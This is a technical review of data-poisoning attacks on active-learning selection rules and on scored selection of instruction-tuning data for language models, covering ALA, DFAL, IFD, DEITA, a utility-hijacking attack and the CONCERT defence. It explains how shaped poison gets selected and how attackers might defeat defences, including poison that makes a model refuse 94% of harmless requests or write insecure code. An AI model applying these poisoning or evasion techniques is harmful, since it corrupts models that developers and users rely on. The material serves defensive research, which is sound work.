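David Miller and colleagues had already poisoned a model through its selection rule in 2017, before ALA. The feature-collision and Double-Cross attacks of 2021 also came earlier, although Zhi and colleagues call ALA a new type of attack for deep learning. The ALA paper cites none of this work. Mendez discusses Double-Cross at length and suggests future research on triggers that make an image more likely to be selected, although Double-Cross already used triggers trained to do this.

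In ALA, Zhi and colleagues tested the same poison against entropy, least confidence, margin and random selection from a pool, with a limited number of labels. They measured how much of the poison each method selected and how strong a backdoor resulted, which the earlier studies did not do.

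## Selection rules designed for hostile data

Double-Cross, the feature-collision attack and ALA all exploited rules that rank samples by the model's predicted probabilities. An operator might resist them by ranking samples in some other way, or by checking the labels after selection. Work on defences goes back at least to *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification* (Pi, Lu and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with text. Several newer rules were designed only to reduce the number of labels needed, and they have had little or no testing against attackers.

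### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) argue in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* that a network's confidence is a poor guide to uncertainty, because a tiny change to an image can make the network confidently wrong. An image can therefore lie close to the decision boundary even if the network gives its class a high probability. Their rule, DFAL, selects the images closest to the boundary.

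A deep network's boundary is curved, so DFAL estimates the distance with DeepFool, an existing algorithm for fooling classifiers. DeepFool treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the image. If z₁ is the raw score of the predicted class and zₖ that of another class, the distance to the boundary between them is roughly

distance = (z₁ − zₖ) / ‖g₁ − gₖ‖

where the gradients g₁ and gₖ describe how fast each score changes with the input values. DeepFool moves the image towards the class with the smallest distance and repeats the calculation until the prediction changes. DFAL selects the images that needed the smallest total change.

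Suppose a two-class network scores one class 3 points above the other on each of two images. Both images then have a margin of 0.905, so margin sampling ranks them equally. If the gradient difference has length 3 for the first image and 30 for the second, their distances are 1 and 0.1, and DFAL ranks the second image first.

DFAL also adds DeepFool's altered copy of each selected image to the training set, with the same label. Each label therefore yields two training images, and the copies should make the network less sensitive to small changes, much as adversarial training does.

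Ducoffe and Precioso tested DFAL on clean data only. The table gives accuracy for one network on handwritten digits and another on sketches from the Quick-Draw collection.

| Selection rule | Digits, 100 labels | Digits, 1,000 labels | Sketches, 100 labels | Sketches, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAL | 82.8% | 98.0% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Core-set | 78.9% | 98.0% | 66.7% | 92.6% |
| Entropy | 58.0% | 96.4% | 52.8% | 91.0% |
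| Random | 77.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% | 89.9% |

Core-set selection picks images that together cover the whole dataset. DFAL was usually as accurate as core-set selection or slightly more so, and it took 127 seconds to choose ten images from 800, while core-set selection took 785 to 892. In one test on pictures of shoes and bags, DFAL was about a point worse than random selection at 100 labels, although Ducoffe and Precioso describe it as always better.

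### A different target for the attacker

DFAL doesn't stop an attacker who can place an image exactly on the boundary. The image's margin and its distance to the boundary are both zero, so it ranks first under both margin sampling and DFAL. For a linear classifier, DeepFool's step is the same projection formula that David Miller and colleagues' attacker used in 2017.

DFAL could help an attacker even when confidence scores are hidden and only predicted labels are visible. The attacker can start from a photograph and a slightly altered version that the network misclassifies, then find the boundary between them with the same halving search that finds a linear boundary.

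An attacker with no access to the model might also do better against DFAL than against entropy sampling. ALA's poison lost its advantage when Zhi and colleagues tuned it on a different model. Ducoffe and Precioso argue that the boundaries of networks trained on similar tasks lie close together, and they found that images DFAL had selected for one network were usually useful for training another. If distances to the boundary also carry over, an attacker could tune poison on a substitute model. But Ducoffe and Precioso's experiment compared the accuracy of the trained networks, so it doesn't show whether two networks would rank the same images first.

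DFAL does limit an attacker in one way, because it scores only a random subset of the pool in each round to save computing time. Suppose the pool holds 60,000 images, 60 of them poisoned, and the operator labels ten per round. If the rule scored the whole pool, the poisoned images could fill the first six batches. A random subset of 800 would contain 0.8 poisoned images on average, so they would take at most about one label in twelve. Any selection rule could use the same precaution, but it would pass over some of the most informative samples.

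### Selecting images unlike those already labelled

Lin, Luley and Xiong designed the system in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (2021) for hostile data. They reasoned that poisoned images tend to lie near the decision boundary, the region uncertainty sampling selects from. Their rule instead groups the unlabelled images into clusters and selects the images in each cluster whose features are farthest from those of any labelled image.

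Lin and colleagues describe adversarial examples, images altered to change the model's prediction, as their measure of uncertainty, but their selection formula doesn't use them. The system makes these examples from images that people have already labelled and adds them to the training set with the original labels, so they need no extra labelling. The size of the changes also measures the model's vulnerability. The operator can stop labelling once every image needs a change larger than a chosen threshold.

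To catch bad labels, the operator keeps a secret set of labelled images and tests the model on it after each round. If accuracy falls by more than a fixed amount, three other people relabel the latest batch. The system discards any image they disagree on. If they agree with each other but not with the original labeller, that labeller's trust score falls.

This check wastes some good labels. If three honest people each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, they will disagree on about one image in seven.

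### One dishonest labeller in eleven

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. A classifier trained on all of them reached 89% accuracy, which became the target. With honest labellers who made mistakes 5% of the time, random selection needed 1,186 labels on average to reach the target, and the new system needed 572. However, crafting the adversarial examples took extra computing.

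In the next test, one of the eleven labellers deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs. With random selection, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, even after all 3,000 images had labels. The new system still reached 89% using about a third of the images, or roughly 1,000 labels, so the dishonest labeller seems to have increased the number of labels it needed by about three quarters.

The 50% accuracy for random selection is surprisingly low. A classifier would score the same by labelling every picture a frog. If the eleven people shared the work equally, the dishonest one would mislabel only about 9% of the airplanes, which shouldn't normally reduce a two-class classifier to guessing. The dishonest labeller may have handled far more than an equal share, or training may have failed for another reason.

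The comparison also changed several things at once. The new system had its own selection rule, extra training images and a relabelling check on the labellers, while the baseline apparently had none. The check is the most likely reason for the difference, because it deals directly with false labels. Random selection with the same check might have done nearly as well.

### Poison made for another system

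For the poisoning test, Lin and colleagues used the feature-collision attack from Shafahi and colleagues, which makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. They generated poison images against the baseline model and kept the 67 that fooled it. With these in the data, the new system reached about the same test accuracy as random selection with half the labels.

That figure doesn't show whether the defence worked. Lin and colleagues explain that the attack is meant to change one prediction and leave overall accuracy alone, so test accuracy would look normal even if every attack had succeeded. The secret test set has the same limitation, since it triggers relabelling when accuracy drops.

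The attacker also did not try to make the new rule select the poison. An attacker who knew the rule would submit images with unusual features. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on pretrained networks nearly does this by pushing an image's features as far as possible from their original values. The image still looks ordinary to a person, so an honest labeller would label it correctly.

Near-copies could also work, because the formula compares candidates with the labelled images without checking how close the candidates are to each other. In an example where features are points on a line, the labelled images are at 0 and 10, a genuine unlabelled image is at 5, and the attacker submits images at 30 and 30.1. The attacker's images are each about 20 away from the nearest labelled image, while the genuine one is 5 away, so if the rule takes two images from the attacker's cluster, it takes both near-copies.

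### Keeping the rule and changing the training

Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, kept entropy sampling and changed how the model retrains. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value before retraining, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ measures how much the earlier training depended on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A new batch can then change unimportant parameters freely, but changes to important ones are penalized.

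This penalty might slow an attack like ALA, which planted most of its backdoor in a single round. But a backdoor can also form in parameters that matter little for ordinary images, and the penalty barely restricts changes to those. It also limits useful changes, which could be harmful early on, when the model still has much to learn.

Fajri and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the unlabelled pool and switches methods every round. In their experiments, however, the system selected images first and then altered some of the labelled ones, so the alterations could not get an image selected. They measured accuracy on altered test images, which is a different problem from poisoning.

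They also describe a rule by Guo and colleagues that prefers uncertain samples in dense regions of the data. It would skip a lone point placed on the decision boundary far from the other data. An attacker could get around this by submitting many similar images, which would make the region around them dense.

### Core-set selection and BADGE

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested core-set selection or BADGE in active learning against poisoned data. Zhi and colleagues attacked only the three uncertainty rules and random selection, and Mendez avoided gradient-based rules because of how much computation they require. The formulas for core-set selection and BADGE still give some idea of what would happen.

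A common version of core-set selection picks the image farthest from every labelled image, treats it as labelled, and repeats. In the example on the line, it would pick the image at 30.1 first. The image at 30 would then be only 0.1 from a chosen image, so the genuine image at 5 would come next. Müller and Böttinger's attack, which gave 500 images almost the same features, should therefore get only one or a few of them labelled. An attacker who knew the rule would spread the poisoned images out instead. The original core-set method can also leave a limited number of outliers uncovered, so a few isolated poisoned images might never reach the labeller.

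BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. It calculates how each image would change the network's last layer if the predicted class were correct, and selects images that would change it in different ways. The size of that change is

‖p − y‖ · ‖v‖

where p lists the predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and v is the feature vector. With two classes, ‖p − y‖ is 0.71 for an even prediction and 0.03 for a prediction of 0.98, so uncertain images usually cause larger changes.

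Müller and Böttinger's images had features close to zero, so their expected change is also almost zero, however uncertain the model is. A batch chosen by BADGE is therefore unlikely to contain more than one of them. However, an attacker could instead use images with very large features, which can score highly without a perfectly even prediction. Backdoor attacks may be harder, because a shared trigger may give the poisoned images similar features and both rules avoid picking similar images, but how much this would help an operator is unknown.

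The closest recent test used data that already had labels. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tried to pick a clean subset of CIFAR-10 after an attacker had poisoned 5% of it and changed the labels. They tested a greedy form of core-set selection and the DeepFool criterion from DFAL, and judged both unsuitable as defences. They note that a rule designed to cover the whole dataset is more likely to select poisoned examples, because they are part of that dataset.

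### When uncertain samples are the clean ones

In Zhao and Wressnegger's test, entropy, margin and least confidence all selected subsets with less than 5% poison, whereas poison made up almost half of ALA's first batch under entropy sampling. The results differ because Zhao and Wressnegger measured uncertainty after the model had trained on the poisoned images and their labels. A trigger is easy to learn, so the model quickly became confident about images that carried it. In active learning, the model scores its uncertainty about an image before training on its label, and an attacker can make that score high.

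The results varied a lot from run to run, so Zhao and Wressnegger rescaled each image's entropy to between 0 and 1 on each of many passes through the data, then averaged the values. Their full method also retrains the model on softened labels for the most uncertain images, which keeps it unsure about them. The method then selects the images with the highest average entropy and trains a new model on only those images.

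With the defence, the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.8%, compared with at least 95% for every attack without it. Average accuracy was 94.4% in both cases. On unpoisoned data, the defence did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by about one percentage point on a harder dataset with 200 classes.

An operator could apply such a filter after labelling, but the work of labelling the poison would already be wasted. The filter also kept only about 55% of the images, which discards a lot of work if people labelled them by hand. In one test, Zhao and Wressnegger first reduced CIFAR-10 to its more informative half and then poisoned it, which is closer to what an active learner would have. The filter then kept about 76% of the images, and accuracy fell by one to two points. The method relies on poison being rarer than clean data, which was barely true of ALA's first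 batch.

### Attackers who know the defence

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Zhao and Wressnegger tested attackers who knew how the defence selects images. One attacker put the trigger only on images with the highest average entropy. Another gave half the poisoned images random labels, so that the model would learn the trigger more slowly. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with the defence in place.

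| Trigger | Ordinary attack | Most uncertain images poisoned | Half of poison randomly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coloured square (BadNets) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 16.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture (Blend) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| Different trigger for each image (IAB) | 1.2% | 3.6% | 30.0% |
| Slight bending of the image (WaNet) | 0.9% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Parts of an overlaid picture (Adaptive Blend) | 5.7% | 11.7% | 15.7% |

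The defence still prevented most of the damage, but knowing about it helped the attacker in every case. Random labels made the backdoor far more likely to survive filtering, but they also weakened the attack. Without the defence, the IAB trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 71%. Every attack in the table depends on false labels, so an honest labeller would prevent them all. Zhao and Wressnegger included a clean-label attack in their main tests, where its success rate was 0.9%, but left it out of the test that poisoned the most uncertain images.

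A fair test of core-set selection or BADGE would likewise need poison tuned for the rule under test, rather than ALA's images, which Zhi and colleagues tuned for entropy. An attacker targeting core-set selection would try to give recognisable photographs features far from the labelled data and from each other. An attacker targeting BADGE would aim for large expected changes in many different directions. The test would also need a run with random selection, to show how much of the attack's success came from the trigger alone.

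## Scored selection of training data for language models, 2026

Selection rules also affect what language models learn. Developers teach a general language model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it (training it further) on records that each contain an instruction and an answer. They collect these records from public datasets, data vendors and other AI models, and often have more than they want to train on. A program called a selector scores every record, and the developers train on the highest-scoring ones.

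Scored selection can keep only a small part of the pool. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, trained models on 6,000 records selected from pools of 100,000 and 300,000. Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, kept 1.75 million of 17.85 million translation records. At those rates, selection could raise the poisoned share of the data at most about tenfold for the translation records and fiftyfold for the larger of Liu and colleagues' pools.

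### From uncertainty to difficulty

The rules from active learning apply to language models with small changes. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. In *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated entropy and margin at each token of the model's own answer and averaged each over the answer. For least confidence, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens the model chose.

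A pool of 99,000 prompts was scored once, before any fine-tuning. On a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models trained on 45,000 prompts chosen by these three rules scored 46.4% to 46.6%, compared with 46.0% for random selection. With 20,000 prompts, all three rules did slightly worse than random selection. A rule designed to pick a representative set of prompts scored 47.6% with 45,000 prompts.

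Bhatt and colleagues assume that nobody writes an answer until the rule has selected the prompt, as in active learning. Most selectors for fine-tuning data instead read an answer that came with the prompt. The one closest to uncertainty sampling is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, based on the model's loss. The loss on an answer is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The score is

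IFD = loss on the answer with the instruction / loss on the answer alone

Suppose two answers each have a loss of 2.0 without their instructions. If adding the instruction lowers the loss to 1.0 for one answer and 1.8 for the other, their scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The selector picks the 0.9 record first because the instruction barely helped the model predict the answer, so the model may still have something to learn about following it. A score above 1 means the instruction made the answer harder to predict. Li and colleagues discard such records because the instruction and answer probably don't belong together.

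IFD is related to entropy, which is the model's expected loss when the next token is drawn from its own predictions, but IFD uses the loss on the supplied answer. *STAR* (2024) likewise distinguishes uncertainty measures that ignore the supplied answer from those that depend on it. An attacker can change an uncertainty sampling score only by changing the input, but can change an IFD score by changing the answer as well. An answer to which the model assigns low probability tends to raise the IFD score.

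Li and colleagues found that a model trained on the top 5% of the 52,002-record Alpaca dataset did better than one trained on all of it. Human judges preferred its answers for 49 of 100 test instructions and the other model's for 26. Liu and colleagues had mixed results with IFD. When they used it to select training data from a carefully assembled pool, the resulting model scored 5.91 on a ten-point instruction-following test, compared with 5.84 for random selection. On a pool with more poor-quality records, IFD selection led to a score of 2.46, compared with 4.93 for random selection.

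They also tried selecting the answers with the highest perplexity, which rises with the loss on the answer. This did worse than random selection on both pools, and the selected answers were typically very short. High-loss records can therefore be useless even without an attacker, much like the unlearnable questions that Karamcheti and colleagues found in 2021.

Other selectors have less in common with uncertainty sampling. *LESS* (2024) describes an influence score, which uses the model's gradients to find records that should lower its loss on a chosen set of validation examples. Liu and colleagues' own selector, DEITA, scores complexity and quality. They asked ChatGPT to rank several versions of the same record, trained smaller models to predict the resulting scores, and added a step that favours variety. AlpaGasus also scores quality.

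### The supplier writes the answer

Most of the attacks described so far had to get past an honest labeller. In scored selection, the supplier provides the answer along with the instruction, so a false answer that scores well goes straight into training unless the developers check it separately.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, by Ren, Lou and colleagues, tests what a dishonest supplier could do with this freedom. The supplier shapes harmful records to score well while keeping their harmful content. It can score its own records with a copy of the selector, but cannot change the selector, the other records or the training process, and never sees which records the developers selected.

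Ren and colleagues used refusals of harmless requests, false facts and insecure code as poison. In the main experiments, 6% to 10% of the pool was poison and the selector kept the top 15%, so the enrichment factor could not exceed 6.67.

The refusals changed the model's behaviour the most. Before the supplier shaped them for the selector, their enrichment factor under IFD was 1.21, so IFD selected them only slightly more often than other records. Shaping raised the factor to 6.07 and increased the share of poisoned refusals that IFD selected from about 18% to 91%. Refusals then made up more than half of the training data, and the resulting model refused 94% of harmless requests, compared with 0% for a model trained on clean data.

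The 0% comes from the clean model, so the increase to 94% doesn't measure how much of the harm came from shaping the records. An experiment with LESS comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. LESS enriched the shaped refusals about fivefold, and the model refused 19% of requests. When Ren and colleagues replaced LESS with a random selection of the same size, the enrichment factor fell to 1.11 and the refusal rate to 1%. IFD and LESS enriched the refusals by similar amounts but led to very different refusal rates, so the enrichment factor alone does not predict the harm.

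### False facts and insecure code

False facts had a smaller effect. In one run, a model trained on clean data chose the true answer to 36.2% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When 200 of the 825 training records were false ones that IFD had selected, the share fell to 30.7%. With 200 false records picked at random from the same collection, it was also 30.7%. The harm seems to have depended on how many false records entered training, not on how high they scored. The same seemed true of ALA's tuned images.

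To make models write insecure code, Ren and colleagues poisoned the data with three known weaknesses, such as failing to verify the other side of a secure connection. DEITA selected all 93 poisoned records, 42% of the data it selected. Over three training runs, the attacked models wrote insecure code in response to 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test prompts, while clean models never did. The attacked models' scores on an ordinary programming test barely changed, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the attack. The selection figures don't exactly match the data used to train these models, because Ren and colleagues trained them before narrowing the poison to three weaknesses and recalculating the selection results.

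The attack worked better against the larger of the three scoring models tested. With IFD keeping the top 5%, the enrichment factor for false facts was 2.84 with the smallest model, 5.12 with the next and 7.04 with the largest. Records prepared with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked against a 32-billion-parameter target, with an enrichment factor of 7.07, whereas ALA's images did not carry over to a different model. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter models belong to the same family, so this test doesn't show whether shaped records would work against an unrelated model.

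*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that quality filters do not reliably remove harmful data.

### Only the top of the ranking counts

A selector that keeps the top-scoring 15% of records discards the rest, no matter how far below the cutoff they score. The average score of the poisoned records therefore poorly predicts how many will survive. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the cutoff is about 1.04. If every poisoned record scores 0.5, they all score above the clean average, but none survive. If half the poisoned records score 2 and half score −3, their mean is −0.5, yet half survive, which is more than three times the rate for clean records.

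Ren and colleagues call this upper-tail account CREST and base it on the enrichment identity given at the start. To compare selectors, they find the cutoff that would select the top 15% of the clean records alone, then measure the share of poison records that score above it. If poison and clean records had the same score distribution, this share would be 15%.

| Poison | Selector | Share of poison above the clean cutoff | Enrichment factor |
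|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | IFD | 62.4% | 3.63 |
| False facts | DEITA | 59.6% | 3.59 |
| False facts | LESS | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0% | 0.17 |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 100% | 6.67 |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0% | 0 |

At least 59.6% of the poison was above the cutoff in every vulnerable pair of selector and poison, compared with at most 0.8% in every immune pair. AlpaGasus still selected a little poison because adding low-scoring records to the pool lowers the real cutoff slightly.

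The gap is wide, but it comes from six pairs, none of them near 15% and none involving refusals. The statistic is also very close to what it is meant to diagnose, since poison above the cutoff is more or less the poison that the selector will pick. It is useful in practice because it can save a training run. A developer can add known harmful records to a pool, score everything once and see whether those records reach the top. This test cannot reveal kinds of poison that the developer did not think to include.

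### Why one selector is not safe for everything

IFD enriched refusals and false facts but selected no insecure code. DEITA enriched insecure code (enrichment factor 6.67) and false facts, but not refusals (0.93). LESS enriched refusals and rejected nearly all the false facts.

The selectors' scoring methods suggest an explanation. A stock refusal fits almost any request, so the request barely helps a model predict it, and its IFD score is close to 1. A program depends heavily on the request, so the request makes it much easier to predict and its IFD score is low. DEITA's quality score comes from ChatGPT's rankings of answers that had been rewritten to be more helpful and detailed. Unlike a refusal, a working program with a security flaw can look helpful and detailed.

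A developer who switched from DEITA to IFD to avoid insecure code would therefore become more exposed to refusals. The low enrichment factors for LESS and AlpaGasus may also overstate their safety, because the false-fact figures come from one fixed pool and don't necessarily show how each selector would handle records tailored to it. The same doubt applies to ALA's results for margin sampling, because Zhi and colleagues tuned their images only for high entropy.

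### Checking the suppliers

Ren and colleagues' defence, CONCERT, needs no examples of poison and does not inspect the records' content. It first looks for suppliers whose records the selector picks too often. If the selector picked records at random, the number from each supplier would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing a fixed number of items from a collection without putting any back. CONCERT calculates the probability that random selection would pick at least as many of a supplier's records as the selector did.

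Suppose a selector keeps 1,500 of 10,000 records, and one supplier provided 100 of the 10,000. By chance, the selector would keep about 15 of that supplier's records. The probability of it keeping 30 or more by chance is about one in 10,000, so a supplier with 30 records selected would deserve a closer look.

With 1,000 honest suppliers, up to about 50 would fall below a 5% threshold by chance, so CONCERT corrects for the number of tests. The stricter of its two corrections, Holm's method, limits the chance of flagging any supplier by mistake. In simulations that shuffled the records among suppliers of equal size, Holm's method flagged at least one supplier 2.9% to 5.1% of the time. A supplier of unusually good data can also be selected more often than chance would explain, so Ren and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to review the supplier's records, not as proof of an attack.

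An attacker can weaken this check by using several supplier accounts. When the poison came from six suppliers, Holm's method detected 28.5% of them for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code, while the less strict correction detected 48.25% and 33.83%. The check also needs reliable records of where the data came from.

### Requiring two selectors to agree

The second part of CONCERT does not require knowing the suppliers. Before selecting records, it adds a second selector that ranks the pool as differently as possible from the first.

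1. Each selector ranks every record from best to worst, as a percentage of the pool.
2. CONCERT compares the first selector's ranking with those of the available alternatives and chooses the one with the lowest correlation.
3. Each record receives the worse of its two ranks.
4. The developers keep the records with the best results, up to the same number as before.

CONCERT scores each record by the worse of its ranks from two selectors. A record in the top 2% for one selector and the top 80% for the other counts as 80%, so it comes after a record in the top 20% and top 25%, which counts as 25%. Poison designed for one selector therefore also needs a reasonably good rank from the other. Unlike in the random mixing of rules that David Miller and colleagues proposed in 2017, a poor rank from either selector can keep a record out.

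This guarantees that every selected record ranks above a certain level in both lists, but the level can be fairly low. If the two rankings were unrelated and the developers kept 15% of the pool, the selection would include every record in the top 39% of both lists, since 0.39 squared is about 0.15. An attacker would then only need to get a record into the top 39% of both lists, without reaching the top 15% of either.

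In the experiments, DEITA was the first selector. CONCERT paired it with AlpaGasus for the false facts and IFD for the insecure code.

| Result | False facts, DEITA alone | False facts, CONCERT | Insecure code, DEITA alone | Insecure code, CONCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment factor | 3.59 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Valuable clean records kept | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 89.5% |

The valuable clean records are the high-scoring clean records that DEITA would have selected. Switching entirely to the second selector would have kept only 51.4% of them in the false-fact experiment and 60.1% in the code experiment. After training with CONCERT, models produced no insecure code in 90 prompts on any of three runs, and the harm from false facts fell by 75%. The false-fact result comes from a single run, and about a tenth of the false-fact poison still entered training.

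Taking the worse of the two ranks matters because an excellent rank from DEITA could otherwise make up for a poor one from IFD. When Ren and colleagues averaged the ranks instead, seven of the 93 insecure-code records got through for this reason.

### What could defeat the defence

The choice of the second selector matters even more. IFD and DEITA both enriched false facts, so requiring them to agree would probably have let many false records through. The correlation rule avoided that pairing by selecting AlpaGasus, without using any information about the poison. But for insecure code, IFD was the only candidate, so that experiment didn't test the rule. The experiments also didn't include a pool with several kinds of poison, where a second selector that stops one kind might let another through.

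Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who knew both selectors and chose the records that did best under the combined rule. The rule selected no insecure code. For false facts, in a pool where the poison was weaker to begin with, the enrichment factor rose from 0.44 to 0.56, still well below the 1.64 for DEITA alone. This attacker could only choose among existing records, and one who wrote new records with both selectors in mind might do better.

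The defence also takes more computing. For a pool of 5,500 records, DEITA needed 0.069 hours on a high-end graphics processor and AlpaGasus 0.97, about 14 times as long. Ren and colleagues point out that this is still far less than the training run takes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of records, adding AlpaGasus as a second selector for a pool as large as the Thai translation data would take over 3,000 processor-hours, though some other selectors need less.

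### Choosing which answers people compare

Language models also learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. This brings back a labeller who acts after selection. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

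where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, so a pair of answers that the reward model scores equally plays the same part as a sample on the decision boundary.

Several systems use uncertainty to choose which pairs to compare. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) collects a human preference only when a pair is uncertain enough, much like stream-based active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a new uncertainty rule. In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), however, picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave only a modest gain over uniform random sampling. Where the gain is modest, random selection would give up little and leave an attacker no rule to exploit.

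No published attack appears to craft comparisons so that an uncertainty rule will select them. Research on poisoned preferences has focused on false labels. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the attacker flips labels in a fixed dataset and cannot add comparisons.

The closest work on active choice comes from Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. Their learner repeatedly picks two options and asks which is better, favouring options with high estimated rewards and pairs about which it is uncertain. An adversary sees the chosen pair and the true preference, and may flip the label up to C times in total. As a defence, the learner gives each comparison the weight

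weight = min(1, α/u)

where u is the uncertainty and α is a constant. With α = 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 has a weight of 0.2, so a false label there does a fifth of the damage it otherwise would. Uncertainty here measures how little the earlier comparisons reveal about a pair. Two familiar answers of equal quality would have a low u even though people might be evenly split between them.

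Di and colleagues proved that the total reward the learner loses grows roughly as d(√T + C)/κ, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, C is the number of labels the adversary flips, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts rewards into probabilities. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so an adversary who flips up to about 100 labels leaves the bound at the same order of magnitude. The learner has to estimate C in advance, and if the adversary flips more labels than estimated, there is no longer a useful guarantee. The weights also reduce how much the learner gains from honest answers about unfamiliar pairs, which are the answers active learning is meant to collect.

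Active selection can also make an AI judge's errors worse when no one is attacking. Developers sometimes use language models to compare answers because people cost more. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that errors may cancel out in a typical sample but not in a selected one. For example, a judge might favour longer answers by ten points on hard questions and shorter ones by ten points on easy questions. Its average bias is zero with equal numbers of each, but if the selection rule picks 80% hard questions, the judge favours longer answers by six points on average.

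Du and colleagues designed a selection rule that discounts comparisons which reveal as much about the judge's bias as about human preferences. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, it reduced the loss from choosing worse answers by an average of 29.1% across 17 judges, compared with a similar rule that ignored the bias. They did not test the rule against an attacker, but an attacker who knew a judge's biases might submit comparisons that are likely to be both selected and misjudged.
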